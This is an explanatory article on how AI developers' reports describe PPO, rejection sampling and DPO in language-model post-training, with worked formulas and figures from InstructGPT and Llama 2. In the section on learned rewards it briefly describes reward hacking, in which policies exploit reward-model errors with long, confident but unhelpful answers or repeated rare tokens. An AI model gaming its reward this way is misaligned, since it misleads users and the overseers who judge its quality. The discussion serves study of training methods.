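# PPO, DPO and GRPO in AI developers' training reports, 2022 to 2026

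## Preference data, reward signals and what a training report discloses

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the text predictor into a usable assistant or a model that reasons through problems. In much of post-training, the model's answers receive scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

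Three algorithms for training models on preference data or reward signals recur in the reports that developers have published since 2022. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the model in small steps on answers it has just generated, using a second trained model to predict how well an answer will score. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a variant of PPO that drops the second model and instead compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. The reports are the main public evidence of which algorithm developers used for each model, and whether they chose it for the quality of its results or to save engineering work.

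### From imitation to comparison

A freshly pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may produce similar questions about Germany and Italy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses this example to introduce supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining but different data, and developers normally mask out the prompt so that the model learns only to produce the reply. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for most later recipes, had roughly 10,000 such examples by Lambert's count. Tülu 3, an openly documented model that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, had about a million, most of them synthetic.

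SFT shows the model one answer per prompt and never an answer to avoid, and somebody has to produce the good answer first. A preference pair requires only a prompt, two answers and a judgement that one of them is better. There is no single correct poem about a goldfish, for example, but a reader shown two can usually pick the better one. When people make the judgements, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now also use language models as judges.

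Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer, and annotators cannot read them all. So developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Usually they start from a copy of the SFT model and add a small output layer that reads off a score after the last token. To fit the scores to the pairs they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise comparisons:

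P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid turns their difference into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 2.0 and answer b at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks a is about 82%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked a, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the annotator picked b, the loss is 1.70, and the update lowers a's score and raises b's.

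Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same 82%, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and two developers' reward curves are not comparable. The formula also puts all answers on one scale, so it cannot represent an annotator who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Lambert treats the formula as an approximation that often works well in practice, which seems about right. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that comparisons from the same labelling task were so correlated that, when all comparisons were shuffled into one dataset, a single pass was enough to overfit the reward model.

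### Learned and verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can do the scoring. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward if the check succeeds. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Tülu 3 introduced. Its RLVR stage was small, at about 10,000 prompts.

A checker works only on tasks with verifiable answers, and it gives full marks to a solution with the right final number and a faulty derivation. A learned reward model can also score tone, helpfulness and poetry, but it only approximates human judgement, and the policy (the language model under training) will learn to exploit its errors. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and rare tokens that a model repeats because they raise the score. This is usually called reward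 hacking, or over-optimisation when the emphasis is on the score rising while real quality falls. Lambert also describes a 2022 demonstration by Anthropic, in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half and trained the policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

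The standard objective guards against this with a second term:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the expected reward of answers y that the policy π generates for prompts x. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. Developers estimate the divergence from the policy's own answers by adding up log π − log π_ref over the tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference model gave it 0.2, that token contributes log 3, or about 1.1, which reduces the reward by 0.11 when β is 0.1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how much training can increase the reward.

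OpenAI added the KL penalty to InstructGPT "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Another argument for the penalty is stability. The policy starts with many abilities that the reward does not measure, and *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives preventing "catastrophic forgetting" as the common reason for the KL term. A verifiable reward mostly removes the concern about a flawed reward model but not the concern about forgetting, so one would expect developers to set β more freely when they use one.

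No setting of β makes a learned reward safe to maximise indefinitely, and Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF. The same β appears in DPO, which addresses the same objective without a separate reward model.

### Fresh answers and stored answers

Training is online when the policy learns from answers it has just generated, and offline when it learns from a fixed set collected beforehand. Online training takes much more compute than an offline method such as DPO, which reads stored pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that online RLHF has to repeatedly sample from the current policy and query the reward model, which is often a large language model itself.

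Newly sampled answers reveal the policy's current mistakes, which stored answers do not. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that sampling from the current policy generally helped even when the reward model was trained on the same preference data that the offline methods used, so extra human judgements cannot explain the gain. The gain was largest where the highest-scoring answers were very different from those the reference model tended to write. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that online learning may often do better but still argues for work on offline methods, particularly those that go beyond the original DPO.

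In practice, many recipes fall between the two. A developer can generate answers with the current model, have them ranked, train on the pairs with an offline loss, and then repeat the process with the improved model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, also places online preference optimisation between the two, because the supervision still consists of preferences but the answers come from the learner or a model close to it. The word "online" in a report may therefore mean that new answers are generated at every update or only every few weeks.

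Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is another hybrid, and the simplest way to use a reward model. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, score them all, keep the best and run ordinary SFT on those. Lambert says successful implementations sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Developers must also choose whether to keep the best answers per prompt or overall. In his worked example, with five prompts and four answers each, keeping the top answer per prompt retains a mediocre reply to the fifth prompt (score 0.6), while keeping the top five overall drops that prompt and takes two replies to the third. The model learns nothing directly from the discarded answers. If developers only pick the best answer when a user asks, and never train on it, the procedure is best-of-N sampling and leaves the model unchanged.

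### What the name of an algorithm leaves open

Training with PPO, DPO or GRPO involves three choices: where the answers come from, where the reward or preference comes from, and which loss turns them into an update. People often conflate these choices. A phrase like "we used DPO" mainly identifies the loss, though the method also constrains the other choices somewhat. PPO and GRPO need answers from the policy or a very recent version of it, and DPO needs pairs.

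Two models from the same institute were both trained with DPO but on very different signals, so the name of the loss leaves much open. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), Tülu 3 and its successor in method, Olmo 3, both went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For Tülu 3's preference pairs, the team mixed answers from the model being trained with answers from other models. For Olmo 3, the preferred answer in each pair came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so model size determined the preference instead of a judgement of the answers.

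The reward in a reinforcement-learning update can also come from any source, because the update uses only its numerical value. In the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, DeepSeek used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general prompts.

A claim that one algorithm beat another depends on what else changed between the training runs. If a developer moves from offline DPO on old preference pairs to GRPO with a checker, the algorithm, the source of the responses and the reward signal all change at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to GRPO alone.

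### Reading a report as evidence

Naming the algorithm is the weakest useful disclosure. A developer's statement that it trained a released model with PPO is good evidence that PPO was in the recipe, but not much evidence for anything else. Readers learn more when the developer also discloses the value of β, the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt, the source of the pairs and the number of rounds. An outsider can then tell how far the policy was free to move and how fresh its data was, and can attempt a replication. Of these disclosures, only an ablation, which repeats the run with one component changed, bears directly on whether the chosen algorithm gave better results than its rival. Without numbers, a statement such as "we found DPO more stable" is an assertion, even if it is quite likely true.

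An ablation's result holds only for the model, dataset and amount of tuning it used, and developers tend to tune the method they already favour. Lambert recalls that the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but that no clearly impactful model came from it until the autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Even an ablation done in good faith that summer could have rejected DPO because the learning rate was too high.

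*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, two of which cover whether a company discloses all the stages of a model's development and the learning objective of each stage. Roughly half of the companies did, fewer than in earlier editions. The average overall score also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because 55 of the indicators were new and several of the old ones had become stricter. The indicators on training methods stayed largely the same, so the decline there is harder to attribute to changes in scoring.

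"Roughly half" probably overstates how many companies disclose their algorithms, because a company can apparently satisfy the indicator on objectives by clearly describing what a training stage did to the model, without naming an algorithm. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train and run its model. Companies that release model weights do not necessarily disclose how they trained the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged 30 out of 100 across all indicators.

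The developer also writes the report and chooses what to include and when to publish it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 only after a significant delay, which drew scrutiny from British lawmakers. Reports seldom describe failed attempts, and a reader who sees only the final recipe cannot tell whether the team tried an alternative and found it worse or never tried it. Even careful reports leave small gaps. By Lambert's reading, the InstructGPT paper gives the number of prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage (31,000) but does not document whether they had already been used in another stage. If a report does not mention a method, that is only weak evidence that the developer did not use it.

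A report may also cover less than its title suggests. The transparency index scores one flagship model per company. Lambert describes only the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family as following the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, so that account of reinforcement learning does not apply to the whole family. Updates between major versions are documented even less. Lambert and Timbers had to rely on a model card for DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, because no full report exists.

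## PPO and rejection sampling, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022 set out three steps: train a model to imitate written answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons, then optimise the first model against the reward model with PPO. OpenAI researchers had published PPO in 2017 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm, and the company had since used it to train language models to summarise text. For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the same method to the much wider range of requests that customers typed into its web interface.

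### InstructGPT's recipe and results

OpenAI started from GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters) and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. It reported using about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage and 33,000 for the reward model. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs. OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example, which prevented the overfitting it had seen when the pairs were shuffled. It trained every policy, including the largest, against a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which saved compute. It had also found that training a reward model of 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

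*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples. Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

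In all of these comparisons, PPO gets credit for gains from the supervised stage. The comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which InstructGPT won about 73% of the time, is a better guide to PPO's own contribution, but it still doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. The SFT model had learned nothing from the 33,000 ranked prompts, so the gain comes from the extra human data as well as from PPO. The SFT baseline had also trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, whereas the policy that PPO started from had trained for only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. And OpenAI's baselines did not include another way of using the same rankings. The result is good evidence that rankings plus PPO beat demonstrations alone, but it cannot show that PPO was the best use of the rankings.

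PPO training also lowered the model's scores on several public language benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI tried strengthening the KL penalty, which exists partly to preserve the model's earlier abilities. Raising its coefficient β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, did not fully reverse the losses on the two benchmarks tested, and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates worked better. It recovered most of the lost performance, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tasks. OpenAI called this variant PPO-ptx, and the paper normally uses the name InstructGPT for it.

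OpenAI used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute to train the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, about twelve times the 4.9 used for supervised fine-tuning but under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second.)

OpenAI stated that the InstructGPT models it offered to customers were trained on the same human feedback as those in the paper, but with a slightly different method. It later listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as models trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, and text-davinci-003 as the PPO model. Many outsiders had assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. Fine-tuning on top-rated answers is close to rejection sampling, except that people select the answers instead of a reward model. OpenAI was therefore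 using a similar method commercially before Meta described its own use of rejection sampling.

Anthropic published the second public PPO recipe later in 2022, in its paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic found that helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict, because a model can become safer by refusing more requests. Meta cited that finding a year later when it decided to train a separate reward model for each goal.

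### One iteration of PPO

Each iteration of InstructGPT's training begins with 512 prompts. The policy generates one answer to each, sampling at temperature 1, so it draws each token with the probability it assigns to that token. The training code stores these answers, called rollouts, along with the probability of every token in them.

The reward model then reads each finished answer and returns a single score. The reference model reads the same answer and supplies its own probability for every token, which gives a KL penalty at each position:

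r_t = −β · (log π(token t) − log π_ref(token t)), with the reward model's score added at the last token

OpenAI used a β of 0.02, so the penalty is about 0.022 for a token that the policy makes three times as probable as the reference model does. The penalty for an answer of 200 such tokens would be 4.4 points of reward, which could easily outweigh the score.

Apart from these small penalties, the policy receives a score only at the end of its answer. If a 200-token answer scores well, that single score doesn't show which tokens deserve the most credit. The critic, also called the value model, is used to work this out by predicting the reward still to come from a partial answer. OpenAI initialised the critic from the reward model so that it began with some ability to tell good text from bad.

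The critic's prediction changes as the answer grows, and PPO uses those changes to assign credit. Let V_t be the prediction just before token t. Then

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

measures how much better or worse the outlook became when the policy added that token. After the last token there is no more reward to predict, so the next V is zero. A token's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic expected, and generalised advantage estimation (GAE) computes it by adding up the later changes with shrinking weights:

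A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_(t+1) + λ²·δ_(t+2) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the sum gives to later changes. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but OpenAI applied no discount.) For example, ignoring the KL penalty, the critic might predict 0.4 at the start of a three-token answer, 0.5 after the first token and 0.9 after the second, and the finished answer might score 1.0. The three changes are then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. With λ at 0, the first token's advantage is 0.1, the immediate change. With λ at 1, it is 0.6, the final score minus the critic's opening prediction. With λ at 0.95, it is about 0.57.

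A low λ makes the update rely more on the critic, so the critic's errors bias it. A high λ makes it rely more on the observed rewards, which avoids that bias but adds noise, because the first token gets credit or blame for everything the policy wrote after it. The appendix on InstructGPT's reinforcement learning gives no value for λ. The choice of λ matters more as answers get longer, and it later became a weak point of PPO in training models to reason at length.

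PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. The risk is a step so large that the policy moves well away from the one that wrote the answers, at which point the advantages no longer describe it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. For each token, it maximises

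min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip forces the ratio into the allowed range and ε is the clipping threshold. OpenAI and Meta both set ε to 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.5 and its ratio has risen to 1.3. The plain product is 0.65, and the clipped product is 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.60. PPO takes the smaller. Since the clipped product stays at 0.60 however far the ratio rises above 1.2, the gradient for this token is zero. The ratio can still rise further, because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one token changes the ratios of the others.

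Clipping is designed to block further movement once the policy has moved far enough in one direction, while still allowing corrections. If the same token had an advantage of −0.5, the products would be −0.65 and −0.60. PPO would again take the smaller, which is now the unclipped one, so the gradient would stay active and push the token's probability back down.

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. Clipping limits how far it moves from its version at the start of the current iteration, which resets with each new set of answers, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from a reference model that stays frozen throughout the run. A policy could stay within the clipping limit in every iteration and still end up very far from where it started.

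OpenAI split each set of 512 answers into eight minibatches of 64 and went through them once. In the first minibatch, the policy has not changed since it generated the answers, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. Clipping can take effect only in the next seven updates, which are so few that it probably affected a small share of tokens. The critic trains alongside the policy, moving its predictions towards the actual rewards. The policy then generates new answers, and the old ones are not used again. OpenAI's run covered 256,000 answers over 500 iterations and used each of its 31,000 prompts about eight times.

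PPO training uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. It updates the policy and the critic, while the other two stay frozen. The training loop needs access to all four, and the memory they take up is one of the main engineering arguments against PPO.

### Llama 2's comparisons and reward models

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with downloadable weights, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also trained a version with 34 billion but held it back because it had not had time to finish safety testing. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the models.

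Meta stopped collecting written demonstrations early, at 27,540 examples. A manual check of 180 examples had found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those written by annotators, so Meta shifted more of the annotation effort to comparisons and collected about 1.4 million of them. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure.

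The strength ratings entered the reward model's loss as a margin, which is subtracted from the difference between the two answers' scores. If the preferred answer leads by 1.5, the loss is 0.20 without a margin. With an illustrative margin of 1, only 0.5 of the lead counts and the loss rises to 0.47. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores of clearly unequal answers further apart.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches. Each new version of Llama 2-Chat wrote somewhat differently from the last, so the team gathered fresh comparisons with the latest models before each new round to keep the reward models accurate. OpenAI's method allowed for the same loop, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its supervised models, so Meta's reward data stayed much closer to the policy being trained.

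Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Clear instructions for making a bomb are helpful in a narrow sense but unsafe, and a single reward model would have to combine both judgments in one score. Touvron and colleagues started both models from chat-model checkpoints because they thought a reward model with different knowledge from the policy might favour invented facts. Meta also trained them on public datasets, including roughly 166,000 comparisons from Anthropic.

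Neither reward model was very accurate on average. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63% of held-out helpfulness pairs, and the safety model on about 65% of safety pairs. GPT-4 picked the annotators' preferred answer 58 to 59% of the time on the same two test sets. Most of the reward models' errors were on close calls. On pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", the helpfulness model's agreement rose to 81% and the safety model's to 94%, while on pairs marked negligible or unsure both were at about 55%, barely above chance. Scores like these will reliably steer a policy away from bad answers but give it rather weak guidance between two good ones.

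For PPO, Meta used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if the safety model scored the answer below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. The paper's formula never adds the two scores together, although Ahead of AI's *LLM Training*, a newsletter article that compares the two companies' recipes, describes it as a linear combination. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, which is presumably why the prompt tags mattered as well.

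### Four rounds of rejection sampling

Meta produced five successive RLHF versions of the model, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. According to Lambert, OpenAI also used some form of the method in WebGPT and in its work on process reward models, as did Anthropic in its helpful-and-harmless assistant. But developers have written little about how they run it. Manning's book chapter *Rejection Sampling* notes that there is no canonical implementation and no accepted explanation of why the method works so well.

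In each round, the team sampled answers from the most recent model and kept the one that the best available reward model ranked highest for each prompt. A reader, citing correspondence with the Llama 2 authors, commented under the Ahead of AI article that the sampling was offline, meaning that Meta generated and ranked answers for the whole prompt set before it began fine-tuning. The answers used for training in each round therefore all came from a single frozen version of the model.

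The possible gain from a round of rejection sampling depends on how far the best sample scores above a typical one. Meta plotted the highest and median reward among up to 100 samples. As the number of samples grew, the maximum rose while the median stayed flat. But each additional sample adds less on average. If scores were normally distributed, the best of 10 samples would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

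The gap also depends on how much the answers vary, because picking the highest-scoring of ten nearly identical answers gains little. Meta found that the best sampling temperature changed during RLHF, so the team had to keep readjusting it. For an RLHF version of the model, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. Higher temperatures make the model pick less probable tokens more often. RLHF had also made the model's answers to factual questions much more uniform, while answers to creative prompts kept more of their variety.

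Meta did rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on its answers, a form of distillation. Meta therefore did not have to sample separately at every size, and the small models learned from better answers than they could have written. However, their results in these rounds show little about how well rejection sampling works for a small model on its own outputs. Meta left the effect of the distillation for later study.

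Up to and including the third version, V3, each round trained only on samples from the version just before it. V3 improved at most tasks but was worse than its predecessors at writing poems with rhyming lines. This kind of forgetting can happen when rhymes are scarce in one round's selected answers, because the next model has few examples to learn from and its own samples will contain even fewer. Meta responded by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training set. Touvron and colleagues report considerable improvement from the change but give no figures. They had noticed the original problem by reading outputs, so the evidence for both the problem and the improvement is the team's judgement.

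Meta also used this pattern of sampling and fine-tuning to address a narrower problem. Early RLHF versions stopped following standing instructions, such as a request to answer as Napoleon, after a few turns. In a technique it called Ghost Attention, Meta attached the instruction to every user message, sampled answers, and then deleted the instruction from all but the first message before fine-tuning on the conversation. This trained the model to follow the instruction without repeated reminders. Meta applied the technique after V3 and reports that the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

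### PPO on top of the sampled checkpoint

After V4, Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected samples and then applied PPO to the resulting checkpoint. The paper describes this as a cycle, with PPO applied "before sampling again", but V5 is the last version it names, so Meta seems to have used PPO only in the final round. Meta ran PPO on the smaller models too, unlike the sampling, and the paper gives settings for each size.

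Touvron and colleagues write that the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling is broader because the model generates many answers to a prompt, while PPO generates just one. PPO is deeper because each answer comes from a policy updated in the previous step. In a round of rejection sampling, every answer comes from the same starting policy.

If a model produces the best answer to a prompt only once in ten thousand attempts, rejection sampling with thirty samples will almost certainly miss it, and fine-tuning can only reinforce the best of those thirty. PPO will also miss it at first. But if answers slightly closer to the best one score slightly higher, each update makes still closer answers more likely, and after a few hundred updates the model can produce answers that it almost never gave at the start. The same process also leads the model toward answers that the reward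 model mistakenly scores highly, so more updates bring a greater risk of reward hacking. Unlike rejection sampling, PPO also learns from bad answers, by making them less likely.

The difference between PPO and rejection sampling shrinks when a developer repeats rejection sampling, as the paper points out. Four rounds give four steps of depth, which is still far less than a PPO run of a few hundred iterations. It is an open question how much of that extra depth a model can use when its reward model gives two good answers nearly the same score.

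Meta's PPO settings were close to OpenAI's:

| Setting | InstructGPT | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts | About 1.4 million pairs |
| Reward models | One | Two, for helpfulness and safety |
| Answers per iteration | 512 | 512 |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 64 |
| Clipping threshold ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.01 (7B and 13B), 0.005 (34B and 70B) |
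| PPO iterations | 500 | 200 to 400 |

Meta's β of 0.005 and OpenAI's 0.02 do not show which KL penalty was looser, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. OpenAI shifted its rewards so that human demonstrations averaged zero. Meta whitened its scores (rescaled them to a standard mean and spread), which it says helped balance them against the KL penalty. The matching batch size and clipping threshold suggest more clearly that Meta adopted settings already in use, though Meta does not say how it chose them. Its PPO section also omits λ and the size of the critic, so an outsider repeating the run would have to guess both.

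At 70 billion parameters, an average iteration took about 330 seconds, so 200 to 400 iterations would take roughly 18 to 37 hours. The PPO section does not give the number of GPUs needed to convert this into GPU-hours. On a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 GPUs, 37 hours would be 37,000 GPU-hours, or about 2% of the 1.7 million that Meta reports for pretraining the same model, which would be in line with OpenAI's figure for InstructGPT. This estimate leaves out failed runs, annotation and the four rounds of sampling, but it suggests that computing time is a weak reason for a company of Meta's size to avoid PPO.

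Meta had to speed up generation to run the loop that fast. It trained with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which stores a slice of the model's weights on each GPU and gathers the slices when they are needed for a calculation. This works well in ordinary training, where one pass through the network handles a whole batch of text, but generation requires a new pass for every token, and the system had to gather the weights again each time. Meta measured a slowdown of about 20 times during generation, even with large batches and with earlier calculations cached. It worked around this by assembling the full weights once on each node (a single server with several GPUs), generating all the answers, then freeing the memory and returning to the sharded layout for the update.

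PPO alternates between generating text and training on it every few minutes, and the two jobs require different arrangements of the same weights. Training only on stored text avoids this problem. Rejection sampling also requires generation, but developers can finish all of it before training starts, on separate machines if necessary. This may be part of why Meta left PPO until the end, although its paper gives no reason for the order.

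### How good the result was, and PPO's share in it

Meta's estimate of Llama 2-Chat's progress depends a good deal on the judge. In each round, Meta compared candidate models mainly by reward-model score, to save money and time, and kept human evaluation for major versions. When its two in-house reward models judged the answers, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety from V3 onwards. Meta warns that this measure may favour Llama 2-Chat. It surely does, because the model had been trained for several rounds to score well on those reward models. With GPT-4 as judge and the order of the answers shuffled, the lead was smaller, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

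Human raters gave the 70-billion-parameter model hardly any lead over ChatGPT. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, it won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. The prompts differed from those in the automatic tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they fall in the order one would expect if each judge was less partial than the one before. The human evaluation included no coding or reasoning prompts, and raters agreed least when comparing closely matched models such as these two.

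To guard against over-optimisation, Meta checked its models against a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence from its own reward models. It also asked three annotators per answer to rate quality on a seven-point scale, and found that reward scores tracked their ratings well overall. Touvron and colleagues suggest that repeatedly updating the reward models may have helped, which fits the known tendency of reward models to lose accuracy on unfamiliar text.

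According to the paper, many on the team at first preferred supervised data and suspected that reinforcement learning was unstable, but they came to regard it as highly effective, especially for its cost. However, Meta counts rejection sampling as a reinforcement-learning algorithm alongside PPO. Four of the five versions used rejection sampling alone, so most of the experience behind that judgment did not involve PPO.

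The only direct evidence on PPO is in Meta's chart of successive versions, which shows V5 before and after the PPO stage. Ahead of AI interprets the chart as showing that the version with PPO was better, but neither the article nor the paper's main text gives the size of the difference. An improvement was almost certain when Meta's own reward model was the judge, because PPO had just trained the model to raise that score over hundreds of iterations. GPT-4's judgments are more independent evidence. The human evaluation compared Llama 2-Chat with other developers' models, so it can't show which version of V5 was better.

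In replies that a commenter relayed on the Hugging Face page for *Llama 2*, the authors said that they had used all of the reward-modelling prompts for rejection sampling and most of them for PPO, though they didn't know the exact proportion. If so, any improvement PPO made in V5 probably did not come from new prompts, but it could have come from the additional training. At eight updates per iteration, the PPO version had received between 1,600 and 3,200 more updates than the version next to it on the chart. A fairer test would have used the same extra compute for more rejection sampling. Sebastian Raschka, who writes Ahead of AI, wanted to see a model trained with PPO without rejection sampling first.

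## DPO from the 2023 paper to Llama 3

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy on stored preference pairs without running PPO. The paper appeared in May 2023, two months before Meta released Llama 2-Chat, and small teams adopted the method that autumn. In July 2024 Meta reported that it had chosen DPO over PPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters.

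### From the KL-penalised objective to a loss on pairs

DPO and PPO start from the same objective: the expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If a policy could give any probability to any answer, the one that maximises this objective would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to the reference model's probability for y multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing these products by Z(x), their sum over every possible answer to the prompt x, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

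To see why no other policy does better, write r as β · log(exp(r/β)). The objective for one prompt then becomes

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x)

The second term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* gives the highest value.

When β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer over the worse one by e, or about 2.7. A difference of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148.

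Nobody can compute Z(x) directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. PPO gets around this by sampling answers and moving the policy towards π* in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward function, and the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's determines that function, up to the Z(x) term. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this.

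The last step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one,

P(y_w beats y_l) = sigmoid(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here π, the policy in training, replaces the unknown π*. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Developers already used this loss to fit reward models, but DPO replaces the reward model's score with β times the policy's log-ratio.

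The difference inside the sigmoid is called the margin. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every loss is log 2, or 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of β · sigmoid(−margin). This weight is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round and small for pairs that it already separates well.

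### When both answers become less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 nats relative to the reference model and lowered the rejected answer's by 3. A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so a gain of 2 nats makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4). The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which gives a predicted chance of about 62% that an annotator prefers the chosen answer and a loss of about 0.47.

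Now suppose both answers have become less likely, the chosen one by 4 nats and the rejected one by 9. The margin is again 0.1 × (−4 + 9) = 0.5, and the loss is again 0.47. But the policy is now about 55 times less likely to write the answer the annotator preferred. The lost probability has gone to other answers, and the pair contains no information about their quality.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how, during DPO training, the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected answers dropped consistently while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answers were of high quality. One plausible reason is that two answers to the same prompt share many words and phrases, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely also makes parts of the chosen one less likely.

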